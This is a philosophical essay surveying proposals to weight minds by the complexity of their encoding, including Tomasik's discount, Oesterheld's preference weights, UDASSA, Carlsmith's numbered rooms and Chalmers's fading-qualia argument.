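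The cut-off at 10²¹ bits marks a real limit, because a detector of about that length or longer needs no information from the object, though Almond is right that nothing dramatic happens there. The weight 2⁻ᴷ doesn't measure how much the object contributes. If a 1,000-bit detector finds a mind of 10²¹ bits in a computer, nearly all the information comes from the computer. A 1,000-bit detector might also find a 1,000-bit computation in a rock by supplying the whole computation itself. Both readings get the same weight, but the fraction from the sandstorm example in the first section is close to 0 for the computer and 1 for the rock.

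### Godfrey-Smith's gradient

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith discusses two worries about functionalism in his 2009 paper "Triviality Arguments Against Functionalism". As he summarises them in *Online Papers*, a functional description of a mind either applies trivially to any complex system or only describes behaviour. Tomasik quotes his response, which is to draw "a gradient distinction between more and less natural realizations" among systems that already have the right inputs and outputs.

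This last restriction separates Godfrey-Smith from Tomasik and Almond. A rock doesn't wince, answer questions or look for food, so a theory that requires a human pattern of inputs and outputs excludes it before any grading starts. A silicon brain that controls a body meets this requirement, and the gradient then measures how natural its internal organisation is.

It is hard to say what counts as an output. Tomasik mentions locked-in patients, who may be able to act only through a device that records their brain activity. A brain also slightly alters the electromagnetic fields around it and emits antineutrinos as its carbon-14 decays. Counting only muscle movements would exclude the patients, but counting every physical effect would mean that rocks have outputs too. Tomasik also repeats Godfrey-Smith's own point that some criteria for naturalness may bring back the preference for particular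 physical features that functionalism was supposed to avoid.

### Oesterheld's weights on goals

Caspar Oesterheld applies the same kind of discount to preferences. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, works with cellular automata, simple model universes made of cells that change state by a fixed rule. Nothing in such a universe is labelled as an agent, so he considers every structure, meaning any finite set of cells with the states they are in at a given moment. He then asks what each structure wants. A candidate goal is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each possible history h of the universe. He uses Bayes' theorem to work out how strongly to ascribe u to a structure *str*:

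P(u | str) = P(str | u) × P(u) / P(str)

P(u) is lower for more complicated goals, much as 2⁻ᴷ is lower for longer rules. P(str | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent would choose this structure if it wanted to maximise u. This factor prevents us from ascribing goals that almost anything would serve. Entropy increases around nearly every object, for example, so an agent who wanted more entropy would have no special reason to choose this one. The structure's welfare is then Σᵤ P(u | str) × u(h), and the value of a history is the total welfare of all structures at all times.

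Suppose there are only two candidate goals, keeping a room at 20°C and not caring about anything, with prior probabilities of 1% and 99%. An agent with the first goal picks a certain thermostat design with probability 1/1,000, and an indifferent agent picks it with probability one in a billion. Bayes' theorem then gives a probability of about 99.99% that the thermostat wants the room at 20°C. A rock controls temperature poorly, so suppose the first agent is half as likely to pick it as the indifferent one. The probability that the rock wants the room at 20°C is then about 0.5%.

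Oesterheld also makes the weights for each structure sum to 1. His solution to the rock problem relies on meaningless structures getting high weights only for constant utility functions, which give every history the same value and so don't affect choices. This mostly works in the thermostat example, but the rock still keeps half of the goal's initial 1% weight. Oesterheld sums over every finite set of cells, and even ten cells have 1,023 non-empty subsets, so small remaining weights could add up. He acknowledges that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison between histories.

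He also considers giving each goal its own yes-or-no question, which would let the total weight vary between structures. Doctors similarly diagnose several diseases, or none, from one set of symptoms. Separate questions fit the case of two people on one computer much better, but he adopts the simpler version, in which goals compete.

### Why Tomasik's Bayesian version returns to physics

Tomasik tries a Bayesian version of his own formula, which treats the computation and its encoding as a hypothesis about what produced the physical system:

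P(c, i | p) ∝ P(p | c, i) × P(c, i)

P(c, i) is higher for simpler computations and encodings, and P(p | c, i) is higher for those that predict the physical system well. A computation usually leaves out physical detail, so the prediction has to be probabilistic. For example, if any voltage under 0.5 stands for 0, knowing that a bit is 0 doesn't tell us the exact voltage.

Scientists balance the same two factors when they judge physical theories, weighing simplicity against fit with the data. Tomasik therefore expects that if the system runs for long enough, the best hypothesis will be the laws of physics, rather than something between the extremes of simplicity and detail, such as the program of a mind. The encoding would then map everything to itself.

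To see why, suppose that stating the laws of physics takes 1,000 more bits than describing a brain's program, but that the program leaves one bit of physical detail undetermined at every step. The laws start behind by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the program loses a factor of 2 at each step because it leaves that bit undetermined. The two are equal after 1,000 steps. After 1,100 steps, which is far fewer than a brain runs for, the laws are ahead by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

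Tomasik accepts that it's reasonable to say the system computes the laws of physics. But functionalists wanted to find higher-level, more agent-like computations, and this answer returns them to the physical description they started with. The problem doesn't affect 2⁻ᴷ weights in the same way, because a reading gets no extra weight for reproducing physical detail that the mind doesn't depend on.

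### The choice of language

K depends on which programming language we use. Anyone can design a language in which a five-bit instruction means "apply the rule that finds a torture victim in this rock". K then falls from 1,000 to 5 for the victim, and the victim's weight rises to 1/32, well above the weight of the person at lunch.

People usually answer that changing the language changes K by at most the length of a translator. Here the translator has to contain the rock's rule, so it is about 1,000 bits long and this guarantee is useless. Even a 200-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. The guarantee helps when the difference between two readings is much greater than the length of any reasonable translator, as it probably is between a laptop and a wall, but it doesn't settle how much a silicon brain counts compared with a biological one.

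Almond hopes to find a language as free as possible from prejudice towards particular uses. He proposes to test languages against one another without relying on a third language, a piece of hardware or the laws of physics. A commenter objected that he was replacing one kind of prejudice with another, because he actually wanted a language in which things that are complicated in reality have complicated descriptions.

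The objection is less of a threat to Tomasik. He never claims that the weights measure a hidden fact, and he is even willing to use raw intuition as the measure of complexity, so he can treat the choice of language as one more moral judgement. Oesterheld similarly says that his priors are ultimately subjective. But this makes K less attractive, because two people who disagree about how much a strange mind matters can each choose a language that supports their own view, and they can't use K to settle who is right.

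### The smallest computations

A discount on complexity favours simple computations. Tomasik points out that even a gerrymandered rule can be short if the computation runs for only a few steps. The two-state machine from the rock example is an extreme case. If we call everything before noon the first state and everything after noon the second, any physical process implements the machine. It does so robustly, so Chalmers's conditions don't rule it out.

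If such computations have any moral value, they could outweigh everything else. Suppose a two-state computation takes 20 bits to find and a person takes 100. Each two-state computation then gets 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) times the person's weight. There are also far more of them, because nearly every object contains a great many.

Tomasik offers two replies. One is that V may be so small for short computations that they don't dominate despite their high weight. In this example, V would have to be less than a trillionth of a trillionth of a person's value, and even smaller to offset how many short computations there are. Someone who thinks a two-state machine has no welfare can easily accept this, because V is then zero. It is harder to accept for someone like Tomasik, who extends a tiny amount of concern to very simple processes.

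His other reply is to accept that simple computations dominate. They occur everywhere in physics, whereas minds like ours are extremely rare, so he takes this to support the idea that suffering in fundamental physics may matter more than all human and animal suffering. An agent who accepted this reply would have to worry about particles, even if it had adopted graded discounting to avoid worrying about walls.

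This conclusion is less compelling because a two-state reading gets a high weight whenever a short program can produce the computation, whether or not the object contributes anything to it. A discount that also counted the object's contribution, as the sandstorm fraction does, would give these readings little weight in most objects. It wouldn't help with simple processes that particles really carry out, so the agent would still need a view about V for those.

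### Weights that nobody can compute

No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first one whose K is over a million. But that short program would be a description of that string far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. So an agent can't calculate the weights exactly, even with unlimited time.

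Tomasik replies that a quantity can be the right one to value even if it is hard or impossible to compute. He thinks it's better to approximate what we care about than to optimise something easier to compute that we don't care about. Scientists have a similar problem, since they can't be certain they have found the simplest theory that fits the data.

When someone finds a program that reads a mind in an object, the program's length sets an upper limit on K and therefore a lower limit on the weight. Finding a shorter program raises that lower limit, but there is no general way to prove that no shorter program exists. So an agent might learn that a wall matters more than it thought, but could rarely prove that the wall matters as little as it hoped. Penalizing running time as well as length would make the measure computable, but it would also change the weight given to encrypted minds.

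Oesterheld also points out that an incomputable theory is hard to test against our moral intuitions. His formula might have terrible consequences, such as letting trivial agents dominate, and nobody can run it to find out.

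## What is reduced when an encoding is discounted?

Someone who gives a contrived mind a weight of one thousandth still has to explain what there is a thousandth of. Tomasik means his weights as amounts of concern and Almond means his as chances of finding oneself in a given situation, although their numbers nearly agree. Suppose the contrived mind is in agony. Its weight could mean any of four things:

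- Less consciousness. The mind feels something, but only a thousandth as intensely as an ordinary person in agony.
- A lower probability that anyone is there. The agent thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the reading picks out a mind at all, but if it does, the agony is as bad as anyone's.
- A smaller share of existence. Someone is certainly there and the agony is at full strength, but there is less of it, much as there is less of an experience that one person has than of one that a thousand people have.
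- Less care. A full experience occurs, and the agent gives it a thousandth of the concern it would give an ordinary person's.

These interpretations can lead to different choices. Suppose an agent can end the agony of either 900 ordinary people or a million strange minds, all with the same kind of encoding. If each strange mind has a weight of one-thousandth, the weighted totals are 900 and 1,000, so an agent who only maximises the total helps the strange minds whatever the weight means. But many people don't reason that way. Someone who thinks that no number of pinpricks adds up to torture would help the 900 people if the weight means less consciousness, because a million faint pains are still faint. If the weight means a smaller share of existence, the same person would help the strange minds, because their pain is still torture and there is more of it even after weighting.

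If the weight is a probability, the strange minds probably either all exist or all don't, since they share a kind of encoding. Helping them then has a 99.9% chance of helping nobody, and a cautious agent would choose the 900. It would also have a reason to research the question first, because an answer would move the weight to 0 or 1. If the weight only expresses how much the agent cares, no discovery about the minds would have this effect. The agent could reconsider its values, but another agent who cared equally about everyone would not be making a factual mistake.

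The meanings also have different consequences for you if someone offers to move you into the strange encoding. If the weight means less consciousness, you would lose nearly all the intensity of your experience. If it is a probability, you would be taking a 99.9% risk of ceasing to exist. If it only expresses how much some stranger cares, you have no reason to refuse, except that the stranger may treat you badly afterwards. If it is a share of existence, your life would feel exactly as it does now, and it is much less clear whether you would lose anything.

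The probability reading fits the weight 2⁻ᴷ badly. An agent may well be unsure whether a strange system contains anyone, because theories of implementation disagree. But that uncertainty is about which theory is true, and it gives no reason to halve the probability of a mind with every extra bit in the rule. If Chalmers's conditions are correct, a long rule can lead to a real mind while a shorter one leads to none.

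### A distribution over experiences

UDASSA is the most developed attempt to treat the weight as a share of existence. It combines the universal distribution (UD) with the absolute self-selection assumption (ASSA).

The universal distribution gives each string x the probability that a computer prints it when coin tosses supply the program:

m(x) = Σₚ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over every program p that outputs x. As with Almond's detectors, the shortest program settles the total to within a constant factor. Solomonoff induction makes its predictions from this distribution.

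UDASSA applies the universal distribution to observer-moments. *UDASSA*, a page of notes on Issa Rice's wiki, explains this step with a brain scan. A snapshot of a brain at one moment, encoded in some standard format, is a long string of bits. The string's probability under the universal distribution is the observer-moment's "measure". Under the absolute self-selection assumption, this measure is how likely you are to experience that moment.

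A program could contain the whole scan and print it, but it would be enormous. A much shorter program would probably do two things:

1. Simulate a world from its laws and starting conditions.
2. Apply a finding rule that locates the observer in that world and copies out the observer's state.

If the world takes w bits to describe and the finding rule takes f bits, this program contributes 2^−(w+f) to the measure. Observers in the same world share w, so their contributions differ only because of f. As in Tomasik's formula, contrived observers get little measure because their finding rules have to supply structure that the object lacks, which makes the rules long.

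Strictly speaking, UDASSA assigns measure to an experience, and each place where the experience occurs adds to that measure. If a brain and a wall both contain exactly the same moment of agony, the moment has one measure, and nearly all of it comes from the brain.

UDASSA agrees with ordinary counting in ordinary cases. If a machine makes a perfect copy of you and both of you are equally easy to find, you each contribute the same amount, and together you contribute twice as much as one person. UDASSA also handles infinite worlds. A more conventional method, which assigns probabilities to worlds according to their simplicity and then treats all the observers in a world equally, fails there because a probability can't be spread equally over infinitely many copies. Under UDASSA, it takes about 185 bits to state the time of an observer who lives at a time step with a 56-digit number, and later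 observers generally need more, so the total measure stays finite.

Some of its other results are strange. As *UDASSA* points out, the number 3 is also a very simple string, so it has a high measure. An agent can choose not to care about the number 3, but it is harder to ignore what happens to people. If one person is closer than another to a natural origin for coordinates, and so takes k fewer bits to specify, that person gets 2ᵏ times the measure. Your measure could rise and fall as you walked around a park, although you wouldn't feel any more or less real.

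### From Dai to Christiano

Wei Dai proposed the theory in the late 1990s on everything-list, a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. Hal Finney, a cryptographer who also wrote on the list, published short summaries of the theory. Finney assumed that only "information objects" exist and that the universal distribution gives each one a measure. He also argued for the split into a world and a finding rule, reasoning that such a program would be shorter than one with a specific observer built in.

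Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, apparently reinvented the idea in 2011. According to *UDASSA*, he published a post on 2 April, Dai commented that this had been his own main approach until he gave it up, and Christiano added a note that the two ideas were exactly the same. Nine days later Christiano published a fuller account, using Dai's name for the theory.

Christiano wanted to use UDASSA's probability distribution over experiences to make decisions. People can compare gambles, but they have no built-in way to compare universes that contain different numbers of copies of someone. The distribution lets them treat a choice between such universes as a choice between gambles. He acknowledged that UDASSA had serious shortcomings, including an arbitrary choice of how to measure complexity, but said it was the only theory of its kind he would feel comfortable using for a real decision.

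### The computer two atoms thick

One of Christiano's main arguments for UDASSA concerns a computer that is two atoms thick and runs a simulation of you. Someone could split it into two computers, each one atom thick, and both would keep running the same simulation. Does the thick computer count for as much as the two thin ones together?

If a simulation on a thick computer doesn't matter as much as the simulations on the thin layers it could be split into, then splitting the computer changes how much the simulation matters, and we have to ask when the change happens. The layers might have been able to run independently before anyone separated them, so perhaps physical contact is irrelevant. If two thin computers regularly compared their states and destroyed themselves on finding a difference, it would be odd for this check to merge two people into one. Christiano knew of no way to answer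 these questions without extremely counterintuitive results.

UDASSA avoids them by keeping the total constant. Suppose it takes n bits to describe the world and find the simulation on a one-atom computer.

- A single thin computer has one such description, so it contributes 2⁻ⁿ.
- The thick computer has two, because an n-bit description can point to either layer. It contributes 2 × 2⁻ⁿ.
- After the split, one description points to each thin computer, and the total is still 2 × 2⁻ⁿ.

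Nothing of moral importance happens when a thick computer is separated into two thin ones. The drawback of this view is that a simulation on the thick computer counts for twice as much as the same simulation on a thin one.

Dai challenged this result in a comment. Suppose you learn that you are living on the two-atom computer, and its keeper offers either to move you to a one-atom computer or to toss a coin and shut down your simulation if it lands tails. Moving cuts your measure from two units to one. The coin toss leaves you with either two units or none, an average of one. Under UDASSA, the options are therefore equally good, but hardly anyone would be indifferent between a change they couldn't notice and an even chance of death.

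One reader tried to avoid the result by changing the finding rule. The rule could locate the computer early on and then follow it through time, instead of giving coordinates for every moment. If the computer loses a layer, the rule follows what remains and hardly gets any longer, so you lose almost no measure by moving to a thinner machine. If the computer splits, the rule needs one more bit to choose a half, so each half gets half the measure and the total stays constant. This seems to give the right answer in both cases, but it makes a computer's measure depend on its history. Two thin computers that came from one thick one share its measure, while two that were built separately might each get as much as the thick one had, even if all four run the same simulation in the same way.

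### Dai's measure of care

Dai also objected, more generally, that UDASSA gives a measure to every observer-moment but doesn't connect them to the moments that come next. If someone copies you at time 0 and then copies the copy at time 1, there are three people at time 2. Should you have expected to be the original with probability 1/2, because you faced one fork, or 1/3, because three people remain? UDASSA gives each of the three a measure, but Dai saw no good way to turn those measures into an expectation about your own future. The pure form of the theory would drop the idea that you "become" one of them, and you would make choices using the measures alone.

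Dai gave up UDASSA in favour of updateless decision theory. An agent that follows this theory considers all the situations in which it might be making the same decision and picks the option whose overall consequences it likes best, without first estimating which observer it is. A weight on observer-moments can still be used, but as part of the agent's preferences. Dai suggested calling this a "universal measure of care". When he wrote the comment, he was still undecided whether the measure showed how much each observer-moment exists or only how much he cared about it.

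The keeper's offer is easy to answer on the care version. An agent can begin with the universal distribution and then adjust it, for example by ignoring the thickness of computers. Human values are complicated, and Dai saw no reason why a measure of care should be as simple as possible. But if thickness doesn't count and separate computers do, splitting the machine creates something of value, which again raises Christiano's question of when this happens. The question is less troubling when it is about care, since people's concerns often have vague boundaries. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point about Christiano's argument, noting that philosophers have learned to accept vagueness about many things that matter.

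The freedom to adjust the measure also removes much of the reason for the discount. If 2⁻ᴷ does not measure how much of someone exists, an agent needs some other reason to use it. Carlsmith thinks it would be a kind of prejudice to care less about a person because the number on their door takes longer to write in binary.

### Bostrom's quantity of experience

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed splitting computers before Christiano did, in a 2005 paper on the quantity of experience. He argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, not one, so duplicating a brain doubles the amount of experience without changing what the experience is like. He also argues that there can be a fractional number of identical experiences if a computer has unreliable parts or if its parts run partly in parallel.

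This suggests another way to treat the two-atom computer. The amount of experience could rise gradually from one to two as the layers become more able to run independently, so nobody would have to find the exact moment when a second experience begins. Splitting would still matter, contrary to what Christiano wanted.

Bostrom's fractions resemble shares of existence more than dim experiences, because a smaller quantity of experience can still be fully intense. The fractions depend on how the machine works, not on how hard it is to find, so a reliable computer doesn't lose half its experience because its location takes another bit to describe. Bostrom's account therefore shows how there could be less of an experience, but it doesn't support discounting contrived encodings.

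### Must a smaller share matter less?

UDASSA could be right about how likely you are to find yourself as a given observer without that observer's welfare mattering in the same proportion. A participant in an online forum raised this objection using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome happens in some branch and each branch has its own measure. The participant quoted the physicist Lev Vaidman, who says that however small his measure of existence might be, "I feel the same weight, see the same brightness". If an experience matters because of how it feels, and measure doesn't change how it feels, it is unclear why measure should change how much it matters.

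The participant added that your present branch has many orders of magnitude less measure than the one you were in yesterday, and asked whether your welfare now matters that much less. A defender of measure can accept that it does without much trouble. The other branches that grew from yesterday's hold the rest of its measure, and the measure of everything you can affect has fallen by the same factor, so your choices stay the same.

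Another participant gave two arguments for using one weight for both purposes. The first was that measure is a generalised way of counting, not a feature of the experience. Utilitarians already multiply the value of an experience by the number of people who have it, without implying that each person's experience is more intense. This answers Vaidman's point well, but only for someone who already accepts that measure is a kind of number. Two people are two subjects with two lives, but it is much less obvious that a person on a thick computer is twice as many subjects as a person on a thin one.

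The other argument was that a selfish agent should weigh its possible futures by how likely it is to experience them, and that it would be strange to weigh other people's experiences differently. This argument depends on having a probability distribution over your own future, and Dai denies that UDASSA provides one.

In a related exchange, two writers discussed whether minds with complex encodings are less conscious. One could see why a mind's speed or its number of observer-moments might affect its moral weight, but thought complexity could matter only if it changed what the mind experienced, and suggested asking minds of many different complexities. The other replied that the relevant complexity lies in picking a mind out of the world, not in the mind itself, and that there is no neutral way to choose whom to interview. Interviewers who use only simple methods of communication will miss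 the strange minds, but if they allow any method, the method itself may supply most of the mind that answers.

The same writer argued that counting every computable reading requires the discount, since the total stays finite only if the weights fall exponentially as programs get longer. This doesn't establish 2⁻ᴷ in particular. A weight that fell to a quarter of its value with each extra bit would also keep the total finite, and it would discount strange minds far more steeply. More importantly, an agent needs a finite total to make comparisons. That may be a good reason to adopt a discount as a policy of care, but it's no evidence that the discounted minds feel less or exist less.

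### Which finding rule is the shortest?

Carlsmith doubts that anyone can work out what UDASSA implies. He calls the finding rule a "claw", after the one in an arcade machine, and questions the assumption that the shortest program has a separate part for it. The program might mix the finding rule with the description of the world. The bits that describe the world might also serve as coordinates, which would make whoever lived at that place extraordinarily easy to find.

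Even if the parts are separate, we still need to know which finding rule is shortest. Christiano's result about the thick computer depends on a rule that chooses among something like arrangements of atoms. A rule that chose among computers, or among causal structures, might give the thick and thin machines the same weight. Carlsmith sees no reason to assume that the shortest rule gives the answer Christiano wanted.

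He illustrates the problem with a deliberately absurd case. God tosses a coin, and if it lands heads, creates ten identical people in ten rooms. The rooms are numbered with primes from left to right and contain hats that get larger from right to left. A pigeon singing a Britney Spears song sits on every second hat, and one of the pigeons will someday invent artificial general intelligence. If the coin lands tails, God creates ninety such rooms, and the pigeons have gold neurons. What probability should someone in one of the rooms assign to heads?

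A theory that favours worlds with more people in your situation gives heads a probability of 1/10, since ten of the hundred possible people are in the heads world. A theory that treats you as a random member of whichever world exists gives 1/2. Under UDASSA, the answer depends on whether the shortest rule for locating people uses primes, hats, pigeons or something nobody has thought of. Carlsmith contrasts this with quickly estimating whether it is worth going home for something you forgot. That estimate simplifies an ideal calculation, whereas with UDASSA he can only guess what the ideal calculation would produce.

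This uncertainty, like the choice of programming language, matters most when the rules for finding two observers are similar in length. An agent could be confident that a mind in a wall has a tiny measure and still have no idea how to compare the measures of two people in different rooms.

Carlsmith also asks why, if simple finding rules are so likely, he isn't a quark. A rule for finding observers needs a definition of an observer, which seems long and philosophically difficult, while the description of physics may already contain all that a rule for finding a quark needs. He grants that rival theories don't explain why he is an observer either.

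### Müller's likelihoods

In *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), the physicist Markus Müller uses much of the same mathematics to answer the question Dai thought UDASSA left open. Müller begins with "self states", abstract patterns that describe everything about an observer at one moment. If you are in self state x now, a universal method of induction determines how likely each possible next state is. In his simplest model, a self state is a string of bits that grows one bit at a time, and the probability of the next bit is the chance that a universal computer would print it after printing x.

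Müller intends this as a law about what will happen to you, as well as advice about what to believe. The law depends only on your self state, so the number of copies of you makes no difference. If a brain and a chance arrangement of gas both contain your present self state, he holds that you are the pattern they both represent, rather than one of them without knowing which. On his view, your next experience will probably continue the regularities in your memory. He regards the simple model as preliminary, partly because its observers can never forget anything.

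The likelihoods are not moral weights. Müller's postulates don't mention welfare or even consciousness, and he never suggests that an unlikely self state matters less than a likely one. In one of his examples, you are running a simulation that contains someone called Charlie, and you put a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to her house. Charlie will probably go on experiencing the world without the rabbit, as induction from her self state predicts. The figure on your screen now represents a much less likely observer, whom Müller calls a "probabilistic changeling". He says that if you thought Charlie was conscious, you have no reason to doubt that the changeling is too.

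The theory still has ethical consequences, because it gives a different account of what our actions accomplish. Müller claims that shutting down a simulation doesn't kill the people in it, provided that no information was reaching them from outside. In his view, starting a simulation or giving birth creates material conditions that let us share a world with a conscious being who would have existed anyway. He therefore questions the argument that humanity should colonise the galaxy to make more lives possible. He cites a 2020 paper for further discussion of the ethics of simulated agents.

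On this view, using a contrived interpretation to read a bag of popcorn as encoding a torture victim neither creates a victim nor changes what happens to one. But the same reasoning seems to apply to an isolated computer on which someone has deliberately simulated a torture chamber. If self states exist as mathematical patterns whatever we do, switching that computer on or off neither creates nor rescues a victim.

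## Does an unusual encoding change anything for the observer?

Someone who gives a contrived mind less weight treats its encoding as relevant to how much it matters. According to the equal-concern argument, the encoding is irrelevant because it makes no difference to what the mind experiences:

1. What an observer experiences depends only on relations inside the system, meaning which states lead to which.
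2. A consistent relabelling of the states preserves all of these relations.
3. So the relabelled observer has the same experience as the original.
4. Observers with the same experience deserve the same concern.
5. So the relabelled observer deserves the same concern as the original.

A relabelling here changes the machine as well as our description of it, since a voltage that used to do the job of 0 now does the job of 1. To make "consistent" exact, let f(s) be the state that follows state s in the original machine, and let π(s) be the state that takes over the role of s in the new one, with no two states sharing a replacement. The new machine's rule g must then satisfy

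g(π(s)) = π(f(s))

for every state s. If the two machines start in matching states, they are still in matching states after one step, and therefore after any number of steps. This holds for every starting state, including those the machine never actually reaches.

Premise 2 is therefore purely mathematical. The disputes are about whether experience depends only on such relations and whether people with the same experience always deserve the same concern.

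### Mirror-image people

In Jessica Taylor's mirror-image universe, the relabelling is a reflection. An ordinary clock looks different from one that runs backwards, so we might expect a mirror-image person to see every clock the wrong way round.

Taylor disagrees because of what happens in the brain. Her imaginary scientists find that an ordinary person's brain responds to ordinary and mirror-image clocks with different firing patterns, which aren't mirror images of each other. When a mirror-image person looks at a mirror-image clock, their brain produces the mirror image of the pattern that an ordinary clock produces in an ordinary person's brain, and the physics involved is the same for both patterns.

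One could object that handedness is a real property that physics leaves out, and that experience tracks it. Taylor replies that nobody could detect such a property, and that it would still be more reasonable to identify the experience with the neural pattern. She also sees a problem for the view that experiences could be inverted independently of the brain. If surgeons connected the brains of two people whose colour experiences were inverted relative to each other, it's hard to say whether red would turn into blue as a signal crossed from one brain to the other.

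Graded discounting can have the odd result that mirror-image people count for less than ordinary people. If the rule for reading ordinary brains specifies left and right, a mirror-image brain needs an extra instruction to flip it. If that instruction takes ten bits, mirror-image people count for about a thousandth as much as ordinary people. Mirror-image scientists who started from their own brains would conclude that ordinary people count for less, and nothing in the physics would favour either group. The discount disappears if the rule uses only the distances between parts of the brain, because a reflection leaves every distance unchanged and no extra instruction is needed.

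### Could you tell which one you are?

Tomasik argues for equal concern with a thought experiment in which doctors put you to sleep, make an atom-for-atom copy of you, and lay it on an identical table. When you wake up, you can't tell whether you are the original or the copy. Under his Criterion of Subjective Indistinguishability, if you can't subjectively tell which of two versions of your brain you are, the two deserve equal moral weight. The criterion includes the word "subjectively" because you might find out by asking the doctors.

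Tomasik applies the criterion to increasingly strange cases. It shouldn't matter whether your memories are in neurons, on a disk or in scribbles on paper, as long as your brain could get at them fast enough. A mechanical computer that performs one operation every million years could also be you. The case that troubles him most is a program that stores the position of every proton, neutron and electron in your body as a list of numbers and keeps updating it. These updates don't look like thinking, but the particles in a real brain also just follow simple rules, and we only recognise a mind when we look at the larger pattern. If the same pattern appears in the numbers, Tomasik thinks it's plausible to call it a mind, and this mind couldn't tell itself apart from you.

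The criterion applies only to comparisons between versions of one brain. Tomasik points out that he can distinguish himself from a farmer who never learned calculus by trying to solve an integral, but the farmer obviously matters too. This restriction is not a problem here, because a relabelled observer is always another version of the original.

A more serious problem is that two experiences could be indistinguishable from the inside even if there is more of one than the other. Someone who accepts UDASSA and takes the weight to be a share of existence agrees that you can't feel how large your share is, so no test from the inside could change their mind. The criterion works better against someone who thinks a contrived encoding makes experiences fainter, since we would normally expect people to notice if their pain became a thousand times weaker.

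### Fading and dancing qualia

Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks, qualia. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same qualia. A functional organisation consists of:

- a number of components,
- a set of possible states for each component, and
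- rules for how each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on the system's inputs.

The two systems must also be in corresponding states, since someone who is awake doesn't share the experiences of a sleeping twin. The description must be detailed enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave, which for a brain probably means describing individual neurons. A consistent relabelling preserves all of this, so if Chalmers is right, a relabelled observer has exactly the same experience as the original.

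Chalmers begins by supposing, for the sake of argument, that a silicon robot has the same organisation as his brain but feels nothing. We could turn him into the robot by replacing his neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. He imagines being at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, watching players in bright red and yellow uniforms. At some point in the series of replacements, his experience must disappear. If it disappeared all at once, replacing a single neuron could switch off a whole field of experience, and putting the neuron back would switch it on again. He finds that extremely implausible.

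The alternative is that his experience fades. Someone halfway through the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would see pale pink uniforms and feel only a twinge in his head. But Joe's brain works the same way as before, so he would still talk about the bright red uniforms and complain about his headache. He would be perfectly rational but wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers thinks it's far more likely that experience doesn't fade.

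Searle has suggested that someone in Joe's position might know that something was wrong, and be horrified to find himself going blind while hearing his own voice calmly describe a red object. Chalmers replies that no process is left to support the horror or the new belief, because the remaining neurons are doing what they always did and the chips do what the missing neurons would have done.

Some patients with brain damage insist that they can see when they are blind, but unlike Joe, they have impaired reasoning. Chalmers examines the intermediate cases directly and gives a separate reason for rejecting them. His argument therefore differs from the claim that a heap of sand must always remain a heap as grains are removed one by one, which ignores the cases in between.

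This argument leaves open whether the robot's experience is of the same kind, since it might see blue where he sees red. To rule that out, Chalmers divides the replacements into ten stages. If the colour changes from red to blue across them, at least one stage must make a noticeable difference. We could install the silicon circuit for that stage in his head as a backup and add a switch. Each time we flipped the switch, his experience of the apple would change from red to blue or back. But his brain would process everything exactly as before, so he wouldn't notice, even while paying full attention. Chalmers finds these "dancing qualia" even harder to believe in than fading ones.

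Chalmers presents both arguments as reasons for thinking one hypothesis more plausible than another, not as proofs. They concern what the laws of nature allow, not everything we can imagine. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle could be true even if no system without neurons were conscious, because the laws of nature might prevent any other material from having the right organisation. There would then be no conscious computers to relabel.

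Tomasik uses the same neuron-replacement thought experiment to argue that the material of a brain doesn't matter, although he sharply disagrees with Chalmers about what consciousness is. So a person can accept this part of the equal-concern argument without believing in irreducible qualia.

### The numbered rooms

An agent could accept that two people have the same experience and still care about one of them less. Joe Carlsmith tests this with a thought experiment in which God puts a million identical people, all named Joe, in white rooms numbered from 1 to 1,000,000. Carlsmith assumes for the sake of the example that the shortest rule for finding a particular Joe includes that Joe's room number in binary.

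In Carlsmith's version of the universal distribution, tosses of a three-sided coin generate the program, so each extra symbol cuts the program's probability to a third. The number 1 takes one binary digit and the number 10 takes four (1010). The three extra digits reduce the probability by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. With a two-sided coin, the factor would be 8.

| Room | Digits in binary | Weight compared with room 1 |
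|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 4 | 1/27 |
| 100 | 7 | 1/729 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | about 1 in 1.2 billion |

Carlsmith imagines apologising to the Joe in room 100 for giving room 1 a lollipop instead of saving his arm. Discounting room 100 by a factor of 729 would justify this only if an arm were worth less than 729 lollipops, but the factor for room 1,000,000 would justify almost anything.

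He admits that such a preference is coherent, but so is caring more about people with green hats. He calls the preference a kind of prejudice because the Joes have identical brains and suffer equally.

The weights don't work much better as probabilities. Suppose God wakes you once in room 1 and once in room 2, and you remember nothing of the other waking. The weights are 3 to 1, so you should be 75% confident that you are in room 1. A bet that wins $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2 then has an expected profit of $5. But you would take it both times and lose $40 in total. Someone who cares only about the present waking can ignore the other one's losses. Even so, Carlsmith doesn't expect that, three times out of four, he would walk out and find he had been in room 1.

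A defender of graded discounting can reply that equal weights fail when the rooms never end. There are 2ᵏ⁻¹ room numbers with k binary digits, and each gets a weight of 3⁻ᵏ, so the total is

1/3 + 2/9 + 4/27 + … = 1.

Rooms numbered above a million account for only about 0.03% of this total, so it makes little difference whether there are a million rooms or infinitely many. With equal weights, the total would be infinite. It would still be infinite if the weight halved with each extra binary digit, because the numbers of each length would together contribute one half. The program also has to mark where the room number ends, which adds more bits for longer numbers.

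Carlsmith accepts that anyone who wants ordinary probabilities over infinitely many Joes probably has to favour some of them. He also thinks it would be arbitrary to treat the Joes equally only when there are finitely many, since we would have to know whether the row of rooms ever ended before comparing two people in it.

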